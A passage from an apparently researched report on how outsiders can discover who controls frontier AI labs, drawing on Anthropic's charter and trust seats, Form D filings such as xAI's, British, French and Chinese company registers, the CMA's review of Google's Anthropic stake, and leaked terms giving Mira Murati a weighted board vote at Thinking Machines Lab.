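The effect of these percentages depends on who owns the shares. If the founders held 20% of the votes and opposed a change that everyone else wanted, the other holders' 80% would have been enough under the second route in October 2025, but not a month later. If the founders held 30%, they could have blocked the second route all along. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell which case applied, because the charter doesn't list holders or identify the founders. Its definition of "Founders" comes from an unpublished Voting Agreement. By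 late 2025, however, it was public that Google and Amazon, two of the largest investors, had no voting shares.

An amendment of this kind also needed the support of at least 75% of the board. The 2024 charter provided for five directors, with the Trust electing two from July and three from November. Holders of voting common shares elected one of the other two, and a group of preferred shareholders elected the second. An amendment therefore needed four directors, at least two of them chosen by the Trust. Stein-Perlman thought this would protect the Trust well against changes to the charter. He still worried about the trust agreement, which he couldn't see, and concluded that it probably gave shareholders most of their power over the Trust.

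Drake Thomas, a second reader, paid $60 for the March 2025 version. It kept the thresholds but added a clause that was not in the 2023 version. For matters listed in the Investors' Rights Agreement, which is also unpublished, the board might need the approval of either the preferred shareholders' director or 61% of all directors. Three of five directors make up only 60%, so if the clause applied, the three directors chosen by the Trust would fall one vote short despite being a majority. Thomas thought the list might include dismissing the chief executive but could not check. Stein-Perlman had posted nearly every version of the charter but had not compared them closely and had missed the clause.

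*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2026, describes a version of the charter that Anthropic had filed a few weeks earlier in preparation for going public. This version no longer had the 61% clause. The board now had seven seats: four for the Trust, two for common shareholders and one for preferred shareholders. The charter doesn't name the people who hold the seats, so loops matched names to seats using public announcements and, for Chris Liddell, by elimination.

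One of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026. The vacancy mattered because the chief executive gets a second vote if the board splits evenly, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest. This rule was also in the March 2025 version. With six directors in office, the Trust's three could vote to delay a model and the other three to release it, and Dario Amodei's second vote would decide for release. He presumably couldn't use that vote to save his own job. A Trust that was slow to fill a vacancy could therefore lose its board majority without any amendment.

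The readers disagreed about whether shareholders could override the Trust, the question that had started the exercise. Thomas took the thresholds to mean that enough shareholders could, but loops found nothing in the charter that would let them. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several other classes, so loops inferred that any power to dismantle the Trust must be in the trust agreement.

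The disagreement probably has more to do with interpretation than with any changes Anthropic may have made to the text between the two versions. In 2024 Stein-Perlman had already noticed a clause under which the Class T shares seemed to last until the Trust chose to convert them, and another that protected the Trust for as long as those shares existed. He couldn't reconcile these clauses with the amendment thresholds, called his own reading "crazy", and set the problem aside. He and Thomas both warned that they lacked the legal background to be sure of their readings.

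A lawyer could perhaps have settled what the charter meant, but not what was in the contracts it mentioned. loops thought that the Voting Agreement might bind the Trust in its choice of directors, and that the Investors' Rights Agreement probably still gave the preferred shareholders' director some powers that were no longer in the charter. loops added that Anthropic might publish the Voting Agreement and the trust agreement as part of going public.

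None of the three reported a clause that gave anyone a specific say over training runs or releases. The closest provision loops found was a duty to notify the Trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that its directors could try to stop them. Otherwise, the charter established who chose the directors, but not what those directors could decide or had delegated, which was left to other documents.

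### Reading charters by the hundred

Outsiders can also read charters on a much larger scale. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, the finance researchers Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) used charters to examine whether American start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion were really worth that much. They identified 156 such companies and got the charters from VCExperts, a commercial service with a large stock of scanned copies. Because companies refile whenever they create new shares, most had several versions, and Uber had 20.

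Two researchers hired three lawyers and three law students to extract the terms from the charters. At least one lawyer read each charter, two read most of them, and both researchers reviewed them all. This was slow, but commercial databases were no substitute because they left out some of the most important terms and were unreliable on others.

The payments company Square is an example of what the charters added. In October 2014 it sold new preferred shares at $15.46 each. The press multiplied that price by all 388 million shares and reported that Square was worth $6 billion. But under its charter, the new investors were guaranteed at least $15.46 a share if someone bought the company and at least $18.56 if it went public, ahead of all other shareholders. Shares without that guarantee were worth less, and after adjusting for this, the researchers valued the company at $2.2 billion. When Square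 went public a year later at $9 a share, the investors received enough extra shares to bring their holding to $18.56 for each share they had bought.

*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) estimates that the reported valuations of 135 companies were on average 48% too high. That figure depends on the paper's pricing model, including its assumptions about how risky start-ups are, but the investors' terms came directly from the companies' charters. Some of those terms concern control as much as money. In the working paper version, 24% of the companies had given their latest investors a veto over going public at a reduced valuation.

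The researchers had to leave out 21 of the 156 companies, 14 because they couldn't find the latest charter and seven because the charter lacked essential information. Stripe's charter, for instance, defined the price of one class of shares by referring to a written agreement with the company, and the charter of Mozido, a payments start-up, relied on a contract that the company hadn't filed with Delaware.

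Seven failures among 142 charters is a good record, but researchers who studied control the same way should expect a higher failure rate, because investors usually want price protections in the charter, whereas voting agreements and consent rights routinely go into contracts. A survey of AI labs' charters could establish which labs have supervoting shares and which class of shares fills each board seat. If a charter referred to an unpublished contract, the researchers would know that something was missing. But if a lab had given an investor a say over its decisions through a contract that the charter didn't mention, they would probably record that the investor had no say.

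## Share-sale notices, foreign registers and other companies' filings

A charter creates board seats but does not name the people who fill them. For an American private lab, the easiest official list of directors to get is on Form D, the notice of a private share sale.

### Form D, line by line

The company must file Form D within 15 days of the first sale, which the SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024) defines as the day the first investor becomes irrevocably committed to invest. Filing costs nothing, and anyone can read the form free on EDGAR, the SEC's online database. The table expands on Securities Lawyer 101's list of the form's contents.

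| Part of the form | What the company enters | What a reader learns about control |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, type of entity, state and year of formation | Where to order the charter |
| Related persons | Executive officers, directors and promoters, with a box for each role | Who sits on the board, and which directors also run the company |
| Revenue | A broad band, or nothing | Nothing |
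| Exemption | The rule the company relies on | Nothing |
| Securities | Equity, debt, options or another type | Nothing about votes per share |
| Amounts | Minimum investment, total on offer, sold so far and still to sell | How much money came in, but not what fraction of the company it bought |
| Investors | How many have invested, and how many of them are not accredited | How many buyers there were, but not who they are |
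| Payments | Sales commissions, and proceeds that go to the people named above | Whether insiders are taking money out |

The form has no line for who appointed each director, or for anyone's right to block a decision.

A Form D also goes out of date quickly. Under the SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice*, a company need not amend the form just because it has sold more shares or found more investors, or because a listed person's role has changed. Once the offering ends, it need not amend the form for any reason. An executive who joins the board a week after the filing may therefore be listed only as an executive until the company next raises money.

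### What xAI's forms revealed

On December 5, 2023, xAI filed a notice that it was selling up to $1 billion of shares. It had already sold $134.7 million, with a minimum investment of $2 million, according to CoinDesk (2023). The notice listed Elon Musk as an executive officer and director, and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, as an executive.

xAI had raised $134.7 million of its $1 billion target, from just four investors, when it filed the form. The Decoder's *Elon Musk-backed AI startup X.AI files for $1 billion equity offering* cites a note on the form in which xAI disclosed a binding agreement for the sale of the rest. Without that note, the amounts would have suggested that xAI was far short of its target.

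xAI's Form D didn't name its investors. The most useful fact about the company's ownership at the time came from Musk. *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI* (Wagner, 2023) reported that he had said in November that investors in his social network X would own 25% of xAI. A block of that size could decide a close shareholder vote, but it would have no say if its shares carried no votes. Form D doesn't require companies to disclose such holdings or their voting rights.

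A year later xAI reported raising $6 billion from 97 investors, some of whom had put in as little as $77,593. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Wraps Up $6 Billion in Funding in Latest Round* (2024) notes that xAI again left out the investors' names, its valuation and its revenue. The number of investors suggested that xAI was far below the 2,000-holder limit.

The SEC's index page for that second *Form D* (2024) lists Nevada as xAI's state of incorporation. The form could not have shown that xAI was no longer a benefit corporation, because it has only broad categories of legal entity, such as corporation and limited partnership.

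### Why so many forms are missing

Hanley and Yu, in *Strategic Regulatory Non-Disclosure*, found no matching Form D for about 58% of roughly 44,000 venture capital rounds from 2009 to 2019. Late filing was less common. Among companies that filed within six months, about 80% met the 15-day deadline.

Some of the companies without a form probably broke no rule, because they used the general exemption for private offerings. Companies that do so usually have to file with state regulators instead. But in California, Hanley and Yu found that most companies raising money had filed neither the federal form nor the state notice the researchers looked for. They suspect that at least some were relying on Regulation D without filing the federal form.

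Filing the form shows competitors and potential litigants that a company has money, so the company has reason not to file. In Hanley and Yu's data, companies that filed were more likely to be sued within two years by "patent trolls", firms that make their money from patent suits. When states passed laws to restrain the trolls, more companies filed, which suggests that fear of being sued had kept some from filing.

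A frontier lab that raises $6 billion has incentives both to file and not to file, because it is a high-tech company raising a large round. Companies were more likely to file when a round was large or the press had covered them before, presumably because they had less left to hide. High-tech companies, which tend to have secrets worth protecting, were less likely to file.

The penalty for not filing a Form D is mild. A company that fails to file keeps its exemption, according to the law firm BCLP. In December 2024 the SEC fined three firms a total of $430,000 for not filing, National Law Review reports. That is a small sum for a lab with billions of dollars. A missing Form D is therefore weak evidence that a lab has sold no shares, and outsiders can't infer anything about its board from it.

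### Counting seats on start-up boards

Researchers have still learned a good deal from the forms that companies do file. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) uses them to trace the boards of 7,780 American start-ups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017.

The researchers needed Form D because commercial databases often miss directors who are also executives. They used the forms to identify these directors and to find many of the dates on which directors joined or left. A database called VentureSource supplied most of the investors' representatives, and the researchers looked up the remaining directors by hand. Their data had more executive directors than VentureSource in almost half of cases, and the two sources disagreed about who controlled the board in 49% of them. An outsider who relies on a commercial database for a lab's board could easily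 misjudge who controls it.

Ewens and Malenko treated a group as controlling the board if it held more than half the seats, or exactly half when the other side held fewer. They classed all other boards as under shared control, where independent directors usually have the deciding vote when executives and investors disagree.

After the first round of venture funding, executives controlled 48% of boards and investors 20%. By the second round, the typical board had two executives, two investors and one independent director. By the fourth, investors controlled 62% of boards. This was partly because the founders' stake had shrunk, but the shift persisted after the researchers accounted for the smaller stake.

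Founders also keep more control than they used to. Investors controlled 60% of boards after the second funding round among companies that first raised venture capital in 2003, but about 25% among those that first raised it in 2013. The researchers attribute this to founders' greater bargaining power as private capital became more plentiful. If they are right, founders of AI labs that investors are eager to fund should be in an even stronger position.

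Their method would work less well on those labs, however. Ewens and Malenko stopped at 2017 partly because fewer companies were filing the form. The dates it produces are also approximate. If a director's name disappears between two forms, the researchers usually assume the person left six months before the second.

A larger difficulty is that counting seats ignores who can appoint or replace the directors. Anthropic's seven-member board would probably count as shared control because neither executives nor investors have a majority, even though the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of the directors. OpenAI's board probably would too, although the OpenAI Foundation can replace every director.

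### Registers abroad

A British company has to publish much of what a Delaware company can keep private. Companies House, the British register, provides free copies of companies' articles of association, which cover much of what an American company would put in its bylaws. It publishes statements of how many shares a company has issued and resolutions that change the articles. Companies must also report who their shareholders are.

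A British company must also name its "persons with significant control", broadly those with more than 25% of the shares or votes, or with the right to appoint or remove most of the board. The public register gives their holdings only in bands. For example, Companies House's *OPEN DATA INSTITUTE persons with significant control* lists three people who each have more than 25% but not more than 50% of the votes. They may well have a third each, but one could have 49%.

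The register lists the right to appoint or remove directors separately, as in the Companies House entry for a small company called SLV Holdings. Such an entry would have exposed the difference between Alder and Birch, the two imaginary labs with identical charters. If someone must vote on another person's instructions, British law treats the vote as belonging to the person giving them. Birch's chief executive directs all the founders' votes, which fill three of the five board seats, and so would have to appear on the register as able to appoint most of the board. Nobody at Alder would have such an entry. Birch could still keep the agreement itself private.

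All this depends on companies filing honestly. Companies House warns readers that it does not check the accuracy of what it receives.

Ineffable Intelligence, a British lab led by David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, is probably on the register. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the lab is valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. A company with the same name dates from November 2025, but the name is the only firm link between the two. In spring 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, a CorpSignals page that republishes register data, showed that this company had two directors and one individual holding at least 75%, and that it had issued new shares in March, April and May.

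A Delaware company could have kept the large holding and the share issues private. If the 75% refers to votes, the holder could have rewritten the company's articles alone, because British companies change their articles by a three-quarters vote. But the entry predates the new shares, so the holder's stake may since have fallen into a lower band.

France makes companies file their statutes, which anyone can read online. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a flexible type of company whose statutes must set out how it is run. An outsider can read which bodies govern Mistral and what powers the statutes give them, whereas a Delaware company could put such rules in unpublished bylaws. But the statutes need not list current shareholders, and shareholders can agree privately on how they will vote.

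China's national company register shows who owns a limited liability company and how much capital each owner has committed. Journalists used such records to report that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, held about 84% of the lab in 2024. He held the stake through other entities, so they also had to look up who owned those. If DeepSeek had been a private Delaware company, it could have kept his stake secret.

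The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States.

The exemption made little difference to outsiders, because the reports were for law enforcement and banks and would never have been public. The original rules already exempted companies with a US office, more than 20 full-time employees and more than $5 million in revenue, which covers any established lab. The change mainly meant that young labs with no revenue yet didn't have to report.

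### What investors, funds and creditors disclose

A private lab's investors and business partners may have to publish information about the lab that the lab itself does not. A listed company has to report an investment that is large enough to affect its own results, but it can usually give a dollar amount rather than a percentage stake. Amazon, for instance, does not disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owns. Fortune (2026) reported in June that estimates based on Amazon's filings put the stake in the mid-to-high teens, worth roughly $135 billion to $160 billion. Microsoft reported that its investment in OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2025. Analysts could use that figure to estimate OpenAI's losses, but they could not tell from it whether Microsoft had the power to delay a model.

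Investors sometimes volunteer more. When the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested in Mistral in September 2025, it announced that it would own about 11% of the company and have a seat on its strategic committee.

American mutual funds must regularly publish lists of their holdings, including shares in private companies, and the value they assign to each. Reporters used Fidelity's lists to track the fall in Twitter's value after Musk bought the company. If a fund reports holding a particular series of a lab's preferred shares, a reader can also look up in the lab's charter how many votes those shares carry.

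Bankruptcies can reveal parts of a shareholder list. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) recounts how the estate of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, sold its roughly 8% stake in Anthropic to institutional buyers in 2024. A judge had to approve the sale, so court papers named buyers and the number of shares each would get, details that Anthropic itself did not have to publish.

Another company's prospectus can reveal a lab's contracts. Before Anthropic published its own prospectus, SpaceX's showed that Anthropic was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month for exclusive use of a data center in Memphis. Smalera adds that the contract runs until May 2029 and is worth more than $40 billion. A supplier that important might have some leverage over Anthropic without owning shares in it, but the size of the contract doesn't show whether xAI has ever used that leverage.

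These sources generally reveal more about money and names than about decision rights. Most of the rules requiring these disclosures exist to protect investors and creditors or to help catch financial criminals, and those purposes don't require a lab to disclose who can withhold a model from release.

### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google's investment in Anthropic is unusual because outsiders eventually learned about the rights attached to it as well as its size. This happened because of an antitrust case in which the US Justice Department had proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected, and co-founder Tom Brown said the company would suffer "grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties with AI start-ups, according to Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*.

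In March 2025, The New York Times obtained papers about Google's investment that Anthropic had submitted to the court. The newspaper reported, in a passage that Gruber (2026) quotes, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%. Google had no votes, no board seats and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google had invested more than $3 billion and was due to lend Anthropic another $750 million that September as convertible debt. By then the Justice Department had dropped its proposal.

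Readers of Anthropic's charter could now tell that Google would have no part in a shareholder vote to change the Trust's powers.

But Google had also secured some rights in a side agreement. A few months earlier, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had ruled on whether it could review the partnership as a merger. Its decision, *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), disclosed a side letter, first signed in October 2022, that let Google consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on important business matters. The public version lists two further rights but blacks out both completely, along with the size of Google's stake, which the American court papers later supplied.

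The CMA learned about these rights only in April 2024, 18 months after the first version of the letter, while investigating Amazon's investment in Anthropic. A researcher without the power to demand documents would have had little chance of finding the letter sooner.

The CMA concluded that Google did not have "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that would have let the CMA review the deal. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also bought computing power from Amazon, so it did not depend on Google alone. The CMA examined many internal documents from both companies and found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when it set its commercial policy.

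That is much better evidence about effective authority than a charter or a Form D, because it covers how the two companies behaved. But it addresses a narrower question, since the CMA was investigating competition, not safety. Google might, for example, have had a right to be consulted before Anthropic delayed a major model. The side letter gave examples of the matters it covered, but the published decision leaves them blank after the phrase "significant business issues, including".

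## Leaked funding terms and the reported board vote at Thinking Machines Lab

Labs show prospective investors documents that they show nobody else, and reporters sometimes learn what is in them. This happened to Thinking Machines Lab, the San Francisco company that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, in the spring of 2025. The company was about seven months old and had no product, and investors were preparing to invest $2 billion in it.

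### What reporters found out

The Information reported in the week of May 2, 2025, that Murati had told potential investors the funding round was nearly complete. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz would lead it, at a valuation of $10 billion. According to "documents shared with potential investors", the terms gave Murati a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes combined, plus one.

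The Information also reported that the founding team would hold shares with 100 times the votes of standard shares. When Garfinkle (2025) sought comment for *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*, Thinking Machines declined and Andreessen Horowitz did not reply, so neither confirmed nor denied the report.

The terms were still proposals at that point. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported on June 23, about seven weeks later, that the company had raised close to $2 billion. The $10 billion valuation excluded the new money, which is why later articles put it at $12 billion. A spokesperson again declined to comment.

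The amount, price and lead investor all matched the first report, so the leaked documents were probably genuine and close to final. The match is weaker evidence about the board votes, because the parties could have changed the voting clause without changing the price.

Another reported term, a minimum investment of $50 million, seems not to have applied to everyone. McKay reports the minimum in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*, but the government of Albania set aside only about $10 million for its stake, according to A2 News' *Ahead of the 2025 budget amendment, Minister Malaj presents the normative act*. Either Albania got an exception or the minimum was never firm. Albania's figure is public because governments, unlike venture funds, have to account for their spending.

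Neither the company nor its investors appear to have confirmed the voting terms since. By August 2025, Cliffipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab*, a copy of Wikipedia's article, stated both terms in the present tense as facts about the company. Wikipedia's editors may have had a later report, but someone who read only their summary would not learn that the terms first became known through documents for an unfinished deal.

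### Five votes out of nine

If the board has *n* directors besides Murati, with one vote each, she would have *n* + 1 of the 2*n* + 1 votes. With four other directors, for example, she would have five votes out of nine. She would win every ordinary vote, even if all the others opposed her.

The formula would protect her better than a fixed number of votes. If she had a fixed five votes against four, her opponents could add two directors and beat her six to five. Under the reported terms, her vote would grow to seven when the new directors joined.

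Murati's reported board vote would give her a stronger hold on the board than founders with supervoting shares usually have. Garfinkle notes that it goes beyond even Mark Zuckerberg's control at Meta. A founder with most of the shareholder votes can replace directors who defy him, but until then they can outvote him. Murati could prevail without replacing anyone. At Anthropic, the chief executive's second vote counts only when the board is evenly split, so he already needs half the board behind him.

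Murati would always have only one more vote than the other directors combined, however, and some decisions may need more than a simple majority. On any board of three or more people, she would have at most 60% of the votes. If the company's charter required 61% for some decisions, as Anthropic's apparently could in 2025, she would need at least one other director to agree.

If Thinking Machines Lab is incorporated in Delaware, the state's rules on board meetings would mostly favor Murati. Under the Delaware Code, when a charter gives directors unequal votes, every reference in the statute to a majority of directors means a majority of their votes. Read literally, this lets Murati form a quorum alone, so the other directors couldn't block a decision by staying away. Her extra votes would also apply in board committees unless the charter or bylaws provided otherwise, so if she sat on a safety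 committee, she could outvote its other members.

She would still have to hold a meeting if any director objected, because a Delaware board can act without one only if every director consents in writing. The other directors might then get to hear the proposal and argue against it, though they couldn't defeat it.

### A hundred votes a share

The reported founders' shares would affect a different set of decisions, those that shareholders make. Let *f* be the fraction of all shares that carry 100 votes each. The founders' fraction of the votes is then

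100*f* / (100*f* + 1 − *f*).

The founders would have half the votes if *f*, their fraction of the shares, were 1/101, or about 0.99%. With 10% of the shares, they would have about 92% of the votes.

Founders normally lose voting power as their company sells new shares to investors, but under these terms they would lose little. If their holding fell from 40% of the shares to 10% over several funding rounds, their fraction of the votes would fall only from 98.5% to 91.7%.

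The shares would belong to the whole founding team, though, not just Murati. If she held 10% of all shares, five co-founders held 4% each, and everyone else held ordinary shares, she would have about 33% of the votes and the co-founders 65%. They could outvote her unless they had signed their votes over to her, as the co-founders did at Birch, the imaginary lab with a secret voting agreement.

The founders' shares would protect the team from its investors, while the weighted board vote would protect Murati from the rest of the board, including any co-founders on it.

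Three co-founders have since left for OpenAI and Meta. If they kept their shares and the votes attached to them, employees of two competitors could have a large say in who runs Thinking Machines. A company can prevent this by converting such shares into ordinary ones when the holder leaves, but it isn't public whether Thinking Machines did.

### What Murati's vote would not settle

A director with most of the board's votes can still lose her seat. Under the Delaware Code, shareholders can generally remove a director, with or without cause, by a majority of the votes that elect directors. If one class of shares elects a director separately, only that class can remove her without cause. Murati's position would therefore depend on which shares elect her and who holds them, and the press accounts include neither detail.

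Murati would have more influence over who joins the board. By default, a majority of the directors in office can fill an empty seat that all shareholders elect together, according to the Delaware rule on CounselStack, a legal website. Because the majority is counted by votes, she could fill such a seat alone. She couldn't choose the replacement for a director elected separately by the investors' shares.

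Investors may also have a separate right to approve certain decisions. The law firm Mintz says venture contracts customarily require the consent of one or more investor directors before a company takes on debt, hires or fires executives, enters a new line of business or sells important technology. If Thinking Machines agreed to similar terms, an investor director with one vote out of nine could block Murati on any of these decisions.

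Mintz warns that such vetoes may not be enforceable if they appear only in a contract. The vetoes give some directors more power than others, and under section 141(d) of Delaware's corporation law only a charter can do that. The industry's model charter has therefore referred to these lists since 2018. Delaware's 2024 amendment on such contracts has probably made this precaution less necessary, so a veto may exist even if the charter doesn't mention it.

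Most decisions about AI models may never come to a board vote. *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch, and let anyone download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Releasing weights is among the hardest decisions for a company to reverse, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

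Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) suggests that Murati may decide case by case whether to release later models this way. Unless the board has reserved that decision for itself, she can make it without her weighted vote. The weighted vote would matter only if the other directors tried to stop a release or take the decision away from her.

### Should a founder be able to outvote everyone?

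Nnamdi Okike, a co-founder of the venture firm 645 Ventures, told Garfinkle that such a vote "invalidates the core function of the board", which is to govern major corporate decisions. If one founder can win every vote, the other directors effectively have no say in decisions such as when to sell the company. Okike expected few investors to accept such terms.

Greg Sands, of Costanoa Ventures, called the arrangement a "governance innovation". In 25 years of investing, he had seen the feature in only one other deal, which he came across shortly before he read about Murati's. Investors tend to gain board seats with each funding round, he said, and can end up with more than the founders and independent directors. Ewens and Malenko found the same pattern in their data on start-up boards. A founder who expects many rounds has a good reason to want protection from this.

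That is an argument for limiting investors' power, which doesn't require giving a founder a permanent majority. A board with two founders, two investors and three independent directors would also keep investors from taking over, and it could still stop a founder who was making a bad mistake. The terms Murati reportedly obtained would protect her from independent directors as well.

Justin Stevens, who runs the investment firm Overlap Holdings, offered a different defense of the terms, saying that they sometimes only formalize the control a founder already has. Sam Altman's quick return to OpenAI lends this some support. But the directors who had dismissed him could at least use their votes to win concessions, which Murati's fellow directors could not do under the reported terms.

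Investors might accept such terms because a liquidation preference, the right to be paid first in a sale, can protect their money. Don Butler, of Thomvest Ventures, reasoned that if the start-up failed, a company like Microsoft would probably pay a billion or two dollars to hire Murati's team. Investors with the preference could then expect to get their money back. In the meantime, they would own a stake in a company that might become the next Google.

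Butler's reasoning depends on Murati's team staying together and on Murati being willing to sell, which is the decision Okike thought the board would lose. A liquidation preference also does not protect people outside the company, who would bear much of the harm if the company released a dangerous model. Investors may therefore be right to accept the vote in their own interest, even if it is a bad arrangement for everyone else.

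The weighted vote could help or hurt safety. Murati could block the release of a model she thought was dangerous, even if every other director wanted to release it. She could also release a model that every other director thought was dangerous if she disagreed. A weighted vote makes the quality of the company's decisions depend on one person's judgment, which the rest of the board cannot overrule.

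In June 2026, Murati publicly argued that the AI industry has too few structural checks, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026). If the reported terms are in force, her own board has little power to check her.

### How to check the report

If Thinking Machines is a Delaware company, anyone can check the report by buying a copy of its charter, which would have to include both the weighted board vote and the 100-vote shares.

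The buyer should order the charter that was in force when the round closed in 2025, and any later versions. If the earlier charter has the clause giving Murati the vote and the current one doesn't, she had the vote and gave it up. If neither has it, the parties probably dropped the term before they signed.

Even if the charter lacks the clause, Murati might still control the board through an unfiled agreement, like the one at Birch, that lets her name most of the directors.

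The company's public documents don't establish where it is incorporated. Thinking Machines Lab's *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* (2026) gives the company's name as Thinking Machines Lab, Inc. and applies California law to disputes with users, but a company incorporated anywhere can choose California law. TrademarkDir's *THINKING MACHINES*, which republishes a trademark application from February 2025, gives a San Francisco post office box and no state of incorporation. The original application should name the state, because trademark applicants have to say where they are organized.

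Delaware is the most likely state of incorporation for Thinking Machines Lab, and a status check with the state would probably settle the question. Nobody appears to have published the company's charter, although AI Lab Watch published Anthropic's in 2024.

### The dismissal of Barret Zoph

People's conduct can also be evidence of who holds power. On January 14, 2026, Murati told her staff in a meeting that she had fired Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the company's chief technology officer. Two other researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, resigned by Slack message during the meeting, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, which draws on reporting by The Information. OpenAI announced soon afterwards that it had hired all three.

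Accounts of why Zoph left differ. The Decoder reports that Murati cited poor performance and talking to competitors. According to Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, another outlet reported that she told staff the reason was "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired Zoph, wrote in a memo that he had told Murati on Monday that he was thinking of leaving. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics and that the hiring had been in the works for several weeks, which fits the complaint that he had been talking to a competitor.

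The dismissal does not show that Murati used her weighted vote. Chief executives often fire senior colleagues, and she may have had the power to do it alone, or the board may have agreed with her. She would have needed the extra votes only if the board had opposed her, and neither account mentions a board vote.

Zoph's dismissal says little about whether Murati had the weighted vote. To use invented numbers, a reader might start with a 50% chance that she had it, and think she would have fired Zoph with 90% probability if she had it and 85% if she didn't, because lacking it might have made her a little more cautious. After the dismissal, the reader should put the chance that she had it at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.425), or about 51%.

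The dismissal might reveal more about investors' rights than about Murati's vote. According to Mintz, companies often need an investor director's approval to fire an executive. If Thinking Machines had agreed to this requirement, an investor director presumably approved the dismissal within about two days. Otherwise, Murati had won terms that gave her unusual freedom. Outsiders can't tell which is true, but a report that an investor director had objected and Murati had gone ahead anyway would be strong evidence of her power.

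The episode shows a limit on Murati's effective authority, whatever her votes were worth. She could fire Zoph but could not keep Metz and Schoenholz, whose resignations reportedly surprised her. Five people left that week, four of them for OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that money was the main reason.

### When to believe a leaked term

Outlets also reported leaked details of founders' votes at Anthropic in 2026, which readers could later compare with its prospectus. Readers never get to check most leaks this way, but they can still ask some questions about them. The report on Murati's vote holds up better on some of those questions than on others.

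| Question | Why it matters | The report on Murati's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Had the parties signed? | Either side can change a draft | No, the round was close to final but still open |
| Did reporters have a document or only a description? | People simplify clauses when they describe them | The Information cited documents |
| How many independent sources were there? | Repetition by other outlets adds nothing | One set of documents; Garfinkle credited The Information |
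| What did the source want? | It affects which terms come out | Unknown |
| Could the company deny it? | A false report invites a denial | Yes, but it declined to comment |
| Could the terms have changed since? | Each funding round reopens them | Yes |

The source's motive is hard to judge because The Information named the recipients of the documents but not the person who passed them on. A potential investor who disliked the terms might have hoped publicity would weaken them. Someone close to the company might have wanted to show how eager investors were. Either would have had a reason to draw attention to Murati's power, but would have been less likely to invent a clause that dozens of other recipients could recognize as false.

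The company's silence on the votes is weak evidence, because many private companies decline all questions about funding. Thinking Machines also declined to comment on the reported size of the round, which turned out to be about right. Its silence would carry more weight if it had a habit of correcting false reports.

Together, the answers make it very likely that the documents proposed both terms. The signed deal more likely than not kept them, since its other main terms did not change. It is much less certain that they still apply at the end of 2026.

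Garfinkle notes that a founder can lose such provisions if the company does poorly, because the investors in its next round will ask for more traditional terms. Thinking Machines took more money from the chip maker Nvidia in March 2026 and will use at least a gigawatt's worth of Nvidia's chips, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia did not disclose the terms.

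Leaked figures can change quickly, as they did for the following round. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* cited one person who said the company was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. According to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026), The Information was reporting a round of $5 billion to $6 billion by September 6, with about half of it from Nvidia. The $1 billion figure was a minimum, so it wasn't wrong, but many outlets had repeated it as the size of the round.

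At that price, Nvidia's new investment would buy roughly 6% of the company. If the founders still had 100 votes a share, that stake would have almost no effect on a shareholder vote. Nvidia could still negotiate for a board seat or a veto before investing, and it would have leverage as the supplier of the company's chips.

It is unclear how strong Murati's own bargaining position is. The $40 billion valuation is lower than the $50 billion the company was seeking in late 2025, but more than three times the value at which the 2025 round closed. According to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026), an article on the Russian business site RB.ru, the company was still preparing the round by early November 2026, and a third of its team had left. When the round closes, the company will probably have to file a new charter to create the shares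 it sells. Anyone who knows where it is incorporated could then buy a copy and see whether Murati has kept her extra votes.

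## What safety frameworks say about who decides

The best public source on who approves the release of an AI model is usually the lab's safety framework, a document in which the lab explains how it assesses severe risks and who decides what to do about them. A lab's charter can show who elects its directors, but it rarely mentions AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one.

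### Descriptions, promises and evidence

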